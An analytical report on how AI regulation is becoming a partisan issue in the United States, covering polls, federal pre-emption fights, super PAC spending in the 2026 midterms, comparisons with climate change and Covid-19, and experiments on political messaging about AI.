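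Support for regulating AI may rest on something more stable than worry, such as distrust of large companies or a belief that any powerful technology needs oversight. In Annenberg's survey, 43% of the people who expected AI's impact to be very positive still thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Alternatively, opinion on regulation may lag behind concern, in which case Republicans who have stopped worrying will eventually stop supporting rules. The regulation figures cover only about a year, which is too short to tell which explanation is right. Pew also last asked about concern in June, before Trump's attacks on AI "doomers" in September, so its data cannot show whether those attacks affected concern.

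### How the gap compares with other issues

Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than he has in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better, a gap of 65 points. This was the narrowest gap of the eight, but the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were only 10 or 11 points wider.

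The Annenberg Public Policy Center presents this as a relative lack of polarisation, noting that 22% of people in each party thought Harris would have done about the same on AI, compared with only 6% or 7% on immigration. That difference is real, but 65 points is still a very large gap for a subject on which most people have no detailed views. People can answer a question that names two politicians by choosing the one they like.

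Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about Trump's AI policy than about whether safety matters more than innovation. *Trump and AI* found a 36-point gap between the parties on the policy and a 7-point gap on safety. In the same sample, the parties differed by 73 points on whether Trump is doing a good job as president.

The party gap over AI is wider on questions that touch older political disputes, even when they don't mention Trump. In the ABC News poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. That 30-point gap is nearly twice the gap over extinction. Americans have argued about inequality for generations, and they seem to have carried their positions over to AI.

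Data centres fall somewhere in between. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed having data centres in their communities. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers adjusted for party and ideology. The researchers' article in The Conversation, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, suggests that the issue helped Democrats win. That is possible, but people who had already turned against Trump's party could also have then turned against the data centres he was promoting.

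## Which sides have politicians, companies and campaigners taken?

American politicians, companies and campaign groups are now fighting over AI in legislatures and elections. Republican leaders in Washington want to stop states from regulating AI, and most Democrats want stronger rules. But Republicans disagree among themselves about whether AI needs much regulation, while Democrats mostly disagree about how strict the rules should be. In Britain and the European Union, parties have competed over AI much less.

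### How state legislators began to disagree

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when AI was still an obscure subject there. They describe four triggers that can set the parties against each other over a new issue:

- *Problem definition*: what legislators say is wrong, such as secrecy or racial bias.
- *Policy tools*: what a bill makes people do, from giving a notice to passing a government test.
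- *Stakeholders*: who lobbies and testifies.
- *Policy area*: the field a bill belongs to, such as policing or insurance, with its own committees, lobbyists and old quarrels. Political scientists call this a policy subsystem.

A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 received replies from 129 offices. Respondents from different parties had similar general worries about AI but differed more on government power and the use of force.

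| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% |

Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so each gap has a margin of error of 16 to 18 points. The gaps in the last three rows are too wide to be due to chance. The agreement in the first two rows is less certain, because a real gap of 20 points could easily look like one of 6 or 9 in a sample this small.

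The case studies give examples of the triggers. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on software that courts use to decide whether to release defendants before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents replied that there was no such bias, or that the existing bail system was worse. The Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement and argued that the public should at least be able to see how the software worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed that version unanimously.

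Illinois shows how the choice of policy tool can affect party support for AI regulation. In 2019, both parties supported a law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required some employers that used AI in hiring to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

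In Colorado, different groups testified on different AI bills. A 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI set ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it, one from the software company Clearview AI. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one.

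Jacobson and colleagues call one tactic in these cases "subsystem shopping", which means choosing the policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance. The Colorado bill covered schools as well as police, which kept it from becoming another argument about crime. In Idaho, a civil liberties group told legislators about a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in health benefits, which made the bill look like one about government technology. It also helped that the bail insurance industry, which the software threatened, helped draft the Idaho bill, because businesses that AI disrupts can persuade Republicans to support regulation.

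The cases can't show which trigger matters most, since several changed at once. The Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses and the problem they addressed. All four cases are also laws that passed, so they reveal little about bills that failed because of party conflict.

### Why the early agreement narrowed

Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could support a notice requirement because it was cheap and might head off stricter rules, while Democrats could support it as a first step towards them. That agreement could last only until stricter rules were proposed. Meanwhile, AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had fixed positions, and AI developers learned to coordinate their lobbying more closely.

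This is plausible, but the evidence ends in 2022, so only the Illinois case shows agreement declining over time. Hatz and colleagues found that agreement grew among local officials between 2022 and 2023. The share of Democratic officials who wanted AI regulated rose from 75% to 84%, and the Republican share from 43% to 68%, so the gap halved from 32 points to 16. ChatGPT's release in between probably persuaded many Republicans that AI needed some rules. Democratic officials still supported most specific policies more than Republicans did, even though officials in both parties expected similar effects from AI.

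Colorado later passed a much stronger AI law, then replaced it with a soft one. In May 2026, its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the replacement, which relies on notices, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department were suing over the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Pre-emption

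The main federal dispute has been about pre-emption, where federal law overrides or blocks state laws. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so blocking the states' laws could leave companies with few rules to follow.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Clause in the Republican budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcement |
| November 2025 | Republican attempt to revive the idea | Block enforcement |
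| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Federal lawsuits against state laws; some broadband money withheld from states with "onerous" ones |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Asks Congress for one light national standard |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, by a Republican and a Democrat | No new state duties on AI developers in three areas, including audits |
| November 2026 | The Democrat's revision of that bill | Only weaker state laws give way |

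The Senate removed the first clause by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed the clause, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail, and by November Republicans were trying again (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). That attempt failed too. Trump then signed the executive order, but an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress.

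The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the earlier proposals, covering only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote it, began with a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

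After the midterms, Trahan proposed to turn the bill's limit on state rules from a ceiling into a floor. If, to use invented figures, Congress gave developers 30 days to report a serious incident and New York gave them three, a ceiling would override New York's deadline, while a floor would leave it in place and change only slower state deadlines. Companies that want one national rulebook gain much less from a floor. Trahan's new version also adds audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead alone, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. As in Illinois, a bill that both parties could support is losing that support as its requirements get tougher.

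### What Republican voters think of pre-emption

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes pre-emption, has repeatedly asked voters about it. Toscano and Stone (2026) report in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one in June and November 2025. For their own study, they surveyed almost 6,200 people, most of them in five Republican states and Michigan.

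In an experiment, each respondent heard about a local candidate whose party and position varied at random. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. The respondent then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

Supporting pre-emption hurt Republican candidates badly in the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, among both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning voters. But in the most Democratic states, Republican-leaning voters favoured Republicans who supported it. That result doesn't fit Toscano and Stone's conclusion that no pro-AI position wins votes.

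The random assignment allows a fair comparison between the positions, but it doesn't show how many votes would change. People can easily say they would abandon a candidate over one issue when the survey has told them nothing else about that candidate. The result matters most for primaries in safe Republican seats, where voters can punish a candidate without helping a Democrat.

### The Republican split

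The pro-industry wing of the Republican Party wants light rules and fast construction, partly to stay ahead of China. The populist wing, whose best-known figure is Senator Josh Hawley, distrusts large technology companies. Hawley's campaign against AI has exposed a split with Trump's hands-off approach, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have sponsored a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking.

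State politicians have their own reason to resist pre-emption, which would take away their power. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. At a debate, he objected to the three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

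Vice President JD Vance has moved towards the middle. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. By September 2026, a hostile opinion piece, *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026), was describing his "half-skeptical act" as something other Republicans might copy.

The midterm defeat strengthened the populists' argument. *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون* ("The United States turns on Silicon Valley's tycoons"), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, quotes the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, who wants the party to distance itself from Musk and other technology leaders. The pro-Trump activist Amy Kremer complained that Republicans had bet on AI money and ignored their own voters. But activists don't control the party's policy, and Republican committees and groups had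 taken more than $600 million from technology donors.

### The Democrats' disagreements

Until the autumn of 2026, many leading Democrats avoided the subject. Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, reported on 10 September that party leaders seemed reluctant to fight large technology companies, except over data centres. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within a day, at least 22 elected leaders, most of them Democrats, responded by calling for legislation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). They included several likely candidates for president.

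Their proposals vary widely, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) shows. Sanders and Casar want to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit self-improving models until safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Representative Ted Lieu would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and Senator Mark Warner wants a federal standards agency to lead the testing of models. Other Democrats are closer to the industry. Jimmy Panetta, a California congressman who received nearly $600,000 in support from an industry group, stresses innovation and competitiveness.

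Democrats are also arguing over whether to create a special committee on AI. Several incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one in the House to protect their own powers.

Campaigners for regulation disagree about whether AI should become a party issue. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) distinguishes an "AI Safety" faction, which fears catastrophe and supports candidates in both parties, from "AI Populists", who think the main problem is who controls the technology. The populists want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry. If they succeed, Republicans who favour safety tests may find it harder to say so.

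### Two networks of campaign money

Each side has its own super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The Public First network wants stronger safeguards. The AI company Anthropic is one of the largest funders of the campaign for regulation, and gave $40 million to the network's non-profit organisation, Public First Action.

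Estimates of the two sides' spending differ, but in both the side that wanted more regulation spent more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Gage uses federal filings on direct election spending and finds $44.4 million for all the pro-regulation groups and $27.9 million for the industry's.

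These figures leave out most of the technology money in the election. Musk alone spent more than $445 million, mainly to help Republicans. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Few of these donors care only about AI, but voters who hear that technology billionaires are funding one party may not separate AI from the donors' other interests.

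The two networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The contest angered OpenAI's employees, and Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million.

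### What the midterms can and can't show

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and at least 41 won, while 10 of Public First's 17 won. Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't mean that industry money worked better. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning should expect 38 winners even if its money changes no votes. By Gage's count, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general elections it entered.

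Races in which AI money helped a pro-regulation Republican, or a Democrat the industry liked, are more informative, and they suggest that party mattered more than AI.

| Race | Winner | Loser | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Annie Andrews (D) | Darline Graham (R) | Industry for Graham |
| Colorado, 8th district | Manny Rutinel (D) | Gabe Evans (R) | Pro-regulation for Rutinel |
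| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Scott Singer (R) | Industry for Moskowitz; pro-regulation for Singer |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Shomari Figures (D) | Rhett Marques (R) | Pro-regulation for Marques |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Dan Osborn (independent) | Pro-regulation for Ricketts |

Among these races, Democrats won all four that they contested, whether the AI industry or safety campaigners had backed them. In Florida, a Democrat backed by the industry beat a Republican backed by safety campaigners. These are only a few races, and some of the backers' money went into primaries, but the results give little sign that voters rewarded candidates for having either side's support.

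The two populist groups have the best record, since all ten people they targeted lost. Their combined count is 11 because both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a very bad year for the party, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

The industry's defeats are also hard to count because sources disagree about the position of Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that backed losing Republicans in Maine, Michigan and Iowa. Gage calls it pro-AI, whereas Miller and Morris say that it favours regulation. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the group paid for an advertisement in Kansas that praised AI and warned against letting left-wing politicians regulate it.

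Data centres were a more visible issue than frontier models. According to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli summary of a Politico investigation, 659 Democratic election advertisements mentioned data centres in this election cycle, up from none between 2020 and 2024. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Husted, "the face of data centers" and won 50% to 45.1%. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline".

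Campaigners on both sides have treated such victories as proof that data centres decided the results. But Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, says in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that voters' worries about data centres are part of a broader concern with household costs and taxes. Reason's finding that Democrats who advertised on the issue tended to do worse is also evidence against a large effect, though those candidates may have been running in seats that were harder to win.

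The local ballot measures are firmer evidence of opinion. About 77% of voters in these contests sided against data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). But about half of the measures were in Ohio, as the free-market Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes.

The election has already changed how politicians talk about AI regulation. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida. Donalds then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

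### Trump's statements from September to November 2026

President Trump's position shifted during the campaign, though more in tone than in policy. On 14 September, six days after Coxon's resignation, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.

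In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, after the defeat, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

A Republican who wants to follow the president could use these remarks to justify either a modest testing law or no law at all. Trump has been more consistent about building data centres, and has said that communities that reject them will end up "backwards and poor". That puts him at odds with many Republican voters.

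### Britain and the European Union

British parties have proposed different amounts of AI regulation but have not made it a major dispute. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Liberal Democrats promised a regulatory framework for AI across the economy, while the Conservatives put more weight on investment in computing power, including for research into safe use. But a Conservative government had founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Labour kept it under a slightly different name. A year after taking office, Labour had still not introduced its promised bill.

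The fiercest parliamentary fight was about copyright. In 2025, the House of Lords repeatedly voted to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they used. Conservative and Liberal Democrat peers supported the requirement, while the Labour government opposed it. The Conservatives, traditionally the party of business, backed stricter rules than Labour did, which suggests that being in government or opposition mattered more than ideology.

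The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The main centre-left and centre-right groups both supported it, despite having disagreed the year before over live facial recognition. The centre-right European People's Party had tried and failed to add exceptions to a proposed ban. That dispute resembles the one between libertarians and authoritarians in Britain.

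The large groups in the European Parliament often bargain first and then vote together, so a lopsided final vote is weak evidence that parties agree on every part of a law. These examples also predate the surge of attention to AI in 2026. Still, neither Britain nor the EU has seen a contest like the American one, in which rival companies spend tens of millions of dollars on opposing candidates.

### Between the parties or within them?

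American political leaders are increasingly split by party over AI regulation. A Republican White House has tried to override state AI laws, and Democrats are preparing to protect the stricter ones. Republicans are also divided among themselves, with some senators, state legislators and activists opposing their own leaders. The Democrats' disagreements are less of an obstacle to regulation, because members who disagree about a ban on superintelligence could still vote together for safety tests.

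The Republican split may therefore decide what becomes law. Democrats have 56 senators and need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, so a safety bill that only Democrats supported would fail, however popular it was with the public. If Trump vetoed a bill, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators to reach the 67 votes required in the Senate and, with every member voting, up to 31 Republican representatives to reach 290 in the House. Members of both parties have set up an AI safety caucus in the House, which has more than two dozen members so far.

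## Can leaders and messages turn AI into a party issue?

Leaders can make a technical subject partisan within months, as they did with Covid-19 in the United States. In experiments, messages about AI have changed people's views only slightly, but hardly any came from a politician the participants had heard of.

### How followers learn which side is theirs

An issue usually starts to become partisan when leaders of opposing parties take opposite positions on it before most voters have given it much thought. Journalists report the disagreement, and people who follow politics closely learn which position belongs to their party. Political scientists call these signals from leaders elite cues. Some people adopt their party's position because they trust its leaders' judgement, and others because it feels like part of being a good Democrat or Republican. Supporters who pay less attention learn their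 party's position later or not at all.

In the political scientist John Zaller's account of this process, a person must first receive a message and then accept it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of attentive Republicans who favour an AI testing law hear that their leaders oppose it, compared with 20% of inattentive ones, and that half of those who hear this turn against the law. The law then loses 40% of its attentive Republican supporters but only 10% of its inattentive ones. A new party gap should therefore appear first among people who follow the news.

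Cues are most useful to people on subjects they can't easily judge for themselves. Guber (2021) makes this argument about climate science in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, and it seems at least as true of frontier AI models.

Cues from the opposing party can also affect opinion. Ma and Miles (2025) described a hypothetical trade agreement to Americans and randomly varied which party supported it. People viewed the agreement less favourably both when their own party opposed it and when the opposing party supported it.

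A party gap can open without anyone changing their mind, if voters move to the party that already shares their views. Imagine 100 voters, half from each party, with 70% of each half in favour of an AI law. If ten Republicans turn against the law, support is 70% among Democrats and 50% among Republicans. If instead five Republicans who favour the law become Democrats, and five Democrats who oppose it become Republicans, support is 80% among Democrats and 60% among Republicans. The gap is 20 points either way, so researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly to tell which happened. Any gap on AI will probably come mostly from people adopting their party's view, because so few voters care enough about AI to switch parties over it.

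### Climate change and the Democrats' role

In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought human activity was the main cause of global warming, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026). By 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, and the gap had grown from 20 points to 62.

Many writers blame conservative think tanks and the fossil fuel industry for misleading the public about climate change. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republican voters were also reacting against Democrats. They compared nearly 200 opinion polls with news coverage and found that climate scepticism among Republicans tended to follow messages from Democratic politicians.

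*How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, describes lopsided news coverage of climate change. At times, Democratic politicians appeared in more than half of the stories, and at least 90% of their messages supported climate science or policies to limit warming. Republicans came to appear in fewer than 10% of stories. Even when their opposition peaked, in Barack Obama's second term, only a little over 40% of their messages opposed climate science or policy. Very roughly, 4 stories in 100 contained an opposing Republican message, while 50 contained a supportive Democratic one.

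Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, featured in more than half of Fox News stories about climate change in 2007, the year after his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out. Conservative viewers probably had an opinion about Gore even if they had none about carbon dioxide.

The polls alone can't show that Democrats caused the backlash. Democratic politicians presumably talked more about climate change when new laws were on the agenda, and some Republicans may have disliked the laws regardless of who proposed them. But Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, in which Republicans expressed more doubt about climate science after reading that Democratic politicians endorsed it.

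Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, provides further evidence that politicians' messages matter. Conservatives who followed the news were more sceptical about climate change than those who didn't, but just as likely to reject evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted science, following the news should have made little difference on either subject.

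This research suggests that enthusiastic support from Democrats could reduce Republican support for AI safety rules, even if no Republican leader attacked the rules. Most of the politicians who demanded legislation after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 were Democrats.

Republican messengers might limit party division over AI. For *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland showed 1,850 people an appeal about the dangers of climate change and varied who appeared to have written it. The appeal could be more effective when it was attributed to Republican leaders or military officials. AI safety campaigners might therefore gain more from the support of another Republican senator like Josh Hawley than from that of another Democrat, provided that news programmes gave him airtime.

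### Covid-19 in 2020

Opinion on Covid-19 began to divide along party lines within weeks, a process that took decades for climate change. In late March 2020, 78% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Pew Research Center that the virus was a major threat to public health. By July, the figures were 85% and 46%.

Donald Trump and most Democratic leaders gave their voters very different signals about masks. When federal health officials recommended cloth masks in early April, Trump said he didn't intend to wear one. In June, 76% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told Pew they wore a mask in shops all or most of the time.

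That gap then narrowed from 23 points to 16. Trump wore a mask in public for the first time in July, and more states and retailers began to require masks. By August, 92% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans reported wearing one regularly. Party leaders don't fully control what their supporters do, especially once a rule applies to everyone and most people are following it.

Cues from leaders don't explain the whole partisan divide over Covid-19. The virus hit large, mostly Democratic cities first, so Democrats had more reason to be frightened early on. Canada is a useful comparison because its main parties all treated the virus as a serious threat in spring 2020. Merkley and other researchers found no sign that supporters of different parties there differed much over how serious it was or whether to keep their distance from others.

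### How AI compares

The table shows these changes alongside Pew's figures on concern about AI. Because the questions differ, it can help compare the speed and direction of change, but not the exact sizes of the gaps.

| Opinion | Earlier | Later | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause of global warming | 2001: Democrats 72%, Republicans 52% | 2026: Democrats 90%, Republicans 28% | 42 points in 25 years |
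| Covid-19 is a major threat to public health | March 2020: Democrats 78%, Republicans 52% | July 2020: Democrats 85%, Republicans 46% | 13 points in 4 months |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023: Democrats 46%, Republicans 59% | 2026: Democrats 56%, Republicans 49% | 20 points in 3 years, with the parties changing places |

The parties have moved relative to each other much faster on AI than on climate change, but the gap is still small because Republicans started out more worried. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, who tend to follow politics closely, moved most, as Zaller's account would predict.

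Like climate change, AI is technical, threatens harms that are mostly in the future, and has a rich industry that wants light rules. The two issues differ in who speaks for each side. Republican politicians and activists are openly fighting one another over AI, whereas Republican voters in the 2000s heard about climate change mostly from Democrats. AI also had no equivalent of Al Gore for most of this period. In March 2026, Sanders and Schneier were still complaining in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that few leaders of either party had taken a strong stand.

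Covid-19 is the better guide to what might happen after a serious AI accident. Politicians would have to respond within days to an event that most voters didn't understand, and their first statements could set the party positions. But public health rules closed people's workplaces and required them to wear masks. A law that made companies test frontier models would require nothing of the average voter, so politicians would have less everyday resentment to use.

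### Messages from a politician with no name

Just before the 2024 American election, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran the largest experiment on political messages about AI, surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). They wanted to know why parties that compete over almost everything hardly mentioned AI in their manifestos or their leaders' Facebook posts.

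Many people seemed to want action. Among the 3,304 people in the control group, who read no message, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45% said they would sign a petition about it. Far fewer, only 24%, knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, even though they could win money for a correct answer.

The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to read one of three statements, which they described as coming from a fictitious politician:

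- The *optimistic* statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI.
- The *pessimistic* statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The *balanced* statement called the future uncertain, and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers from it.

Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. They then said whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons, and could choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

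| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Mentioned job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The statements moved opinion slightly in the expected direction. But all three, even the optimistic one, also slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Perhaps just reading about the subject made people feel that governments should act.

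Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to act, but only the optimistic and balanced statements had that effect. The pessimistic statement, which a populist would be most likely to use, increased willingness to sign a petition by about 7 points among people over 65, who vote at high rates.

Willingness to sign also fell most clearly in the United States, by about 5 points for both the optimistic and the balanced statement. In Germany and Italy the falls were between 1 and 3 points and could easily be due to chance. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention by 11 points in Italy and 6 in the United States, but by only 3 in Germany, an increase that was not statistically significant.

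### Why differences narrowed

The statements brought people's views closer together, apparently because people listened to the argument they hadn't already accepted. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about the technology's effect on jobs. The pessimistic and balanced statements increased mentions of job losses, mostly among people who had been optimistic.

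Battiston and colleagues also say that the messages reduced polarisation, which they measure by how many people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition rather than the balanced one. In the control group, about 27% of those willing to sign chose the optimistic petition, 36% the balanced one and 38% the pessimistic one. The estimated effects of the balanced statement imply shares of about 21%, 42% and 38%. The balanced petition's gain came entirely from the optimistic petition's share, which widened the pessimists' lead over the optimists.

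This measure does not capture the distance between parties' supporters, although the researchers found no significant difference in the effects by political ideology.

The politician in the study had no name or party, so the results are a poor test of elite cues. Someone who is optimistic about AI can consider an unknown politician's warning about jobs on its merits. But if she is a Republican and the warning comes from Bernie Sanders, she has a reason to reject it without considering the argument, and her views may move further from his. Party labels could therefore make opinions diverge, whereas they converged in this experiment.

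When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference in policy preferences between people who had read different statements. Real campaigns repeat their messages for months, so they could probably achieve more than a single statement did.

### Describing the benefits and harms

Other researchers have varied what people hear about AI without involving politicians. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans. They told some that AI saves energy and others that it uses as much energy as whole countries, and gave the rest no message. Each message came from either a scientist or a journalist.

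On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, while the positive message raised it by 21. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, measured on a scale of the same length, rose by only 5 points after the negative message and fell by a statistically insignificant 4 points after the positive one. Similarly, in national polls, the parties' worries about AI have changed a lot while their support for regulation has hardly changed.

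The negative message also changed views on subjects it hadn't mentioned. People who read it expected AI to be worse for humanity, by about 11 points, and said they would use it less. Whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. But neither was a partisan figure, so Brodeur and colleagues can't show whether a senator's name would have mattered.

Seeing AI perform a task may affect people more than reading about it. Battiston and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment in which Anelli and other researchers showed workers videos of a language model performing one of the main tasks in their own occupation. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for redistribution. A political campaign could easily show people similar videos.

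Some messages are also more popular than others even when people don't know who wrote them. Toscano and Stone showed American voters statements by five public figures without naming them. 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to exercise moral judgement, 44% with Hawley's claim that AI works against working people, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. Hawley's statement might do worse among Democrats if they knew a Republican senator had written it.

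Campaign professionals are already testing messages that could turn AI into a party issue. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, criticises an AI survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research because the survey's final slide is about finding the messages that most increase support for Democrats. ITIF generally opposes heavy regulation, so it has an interest in discrediting the survey, but it is right that a poll designed to find persuasive wording is a poor measure of what people think.

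The survey by Blue Rose Research (2026) suggests that politicians could make AI more partisan by describing it as one more way for billionaires to rig the economy. In the survey, 88% of people who voted for Kamala Harris think America is rigged for the elite, compared with 41% of Trump voters, a gap of 47 points.

### Adding a party label

A few studies have connected AI with a party, but none varied who supported an AI law and then measured opinion of that law. The most informative is *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), which recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists reject, such as that "Buy American" rules make the country richer. Each participant had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind.

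Before talking to ChatGPT, some participants read a warning that its training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party (Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans). ChatGPT reduced agreement with the mistaken view by 1.20 points on a five-point scale among people who saw no warning, but by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who saw the strongest one. The proportion who completely reversed their view was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest one.

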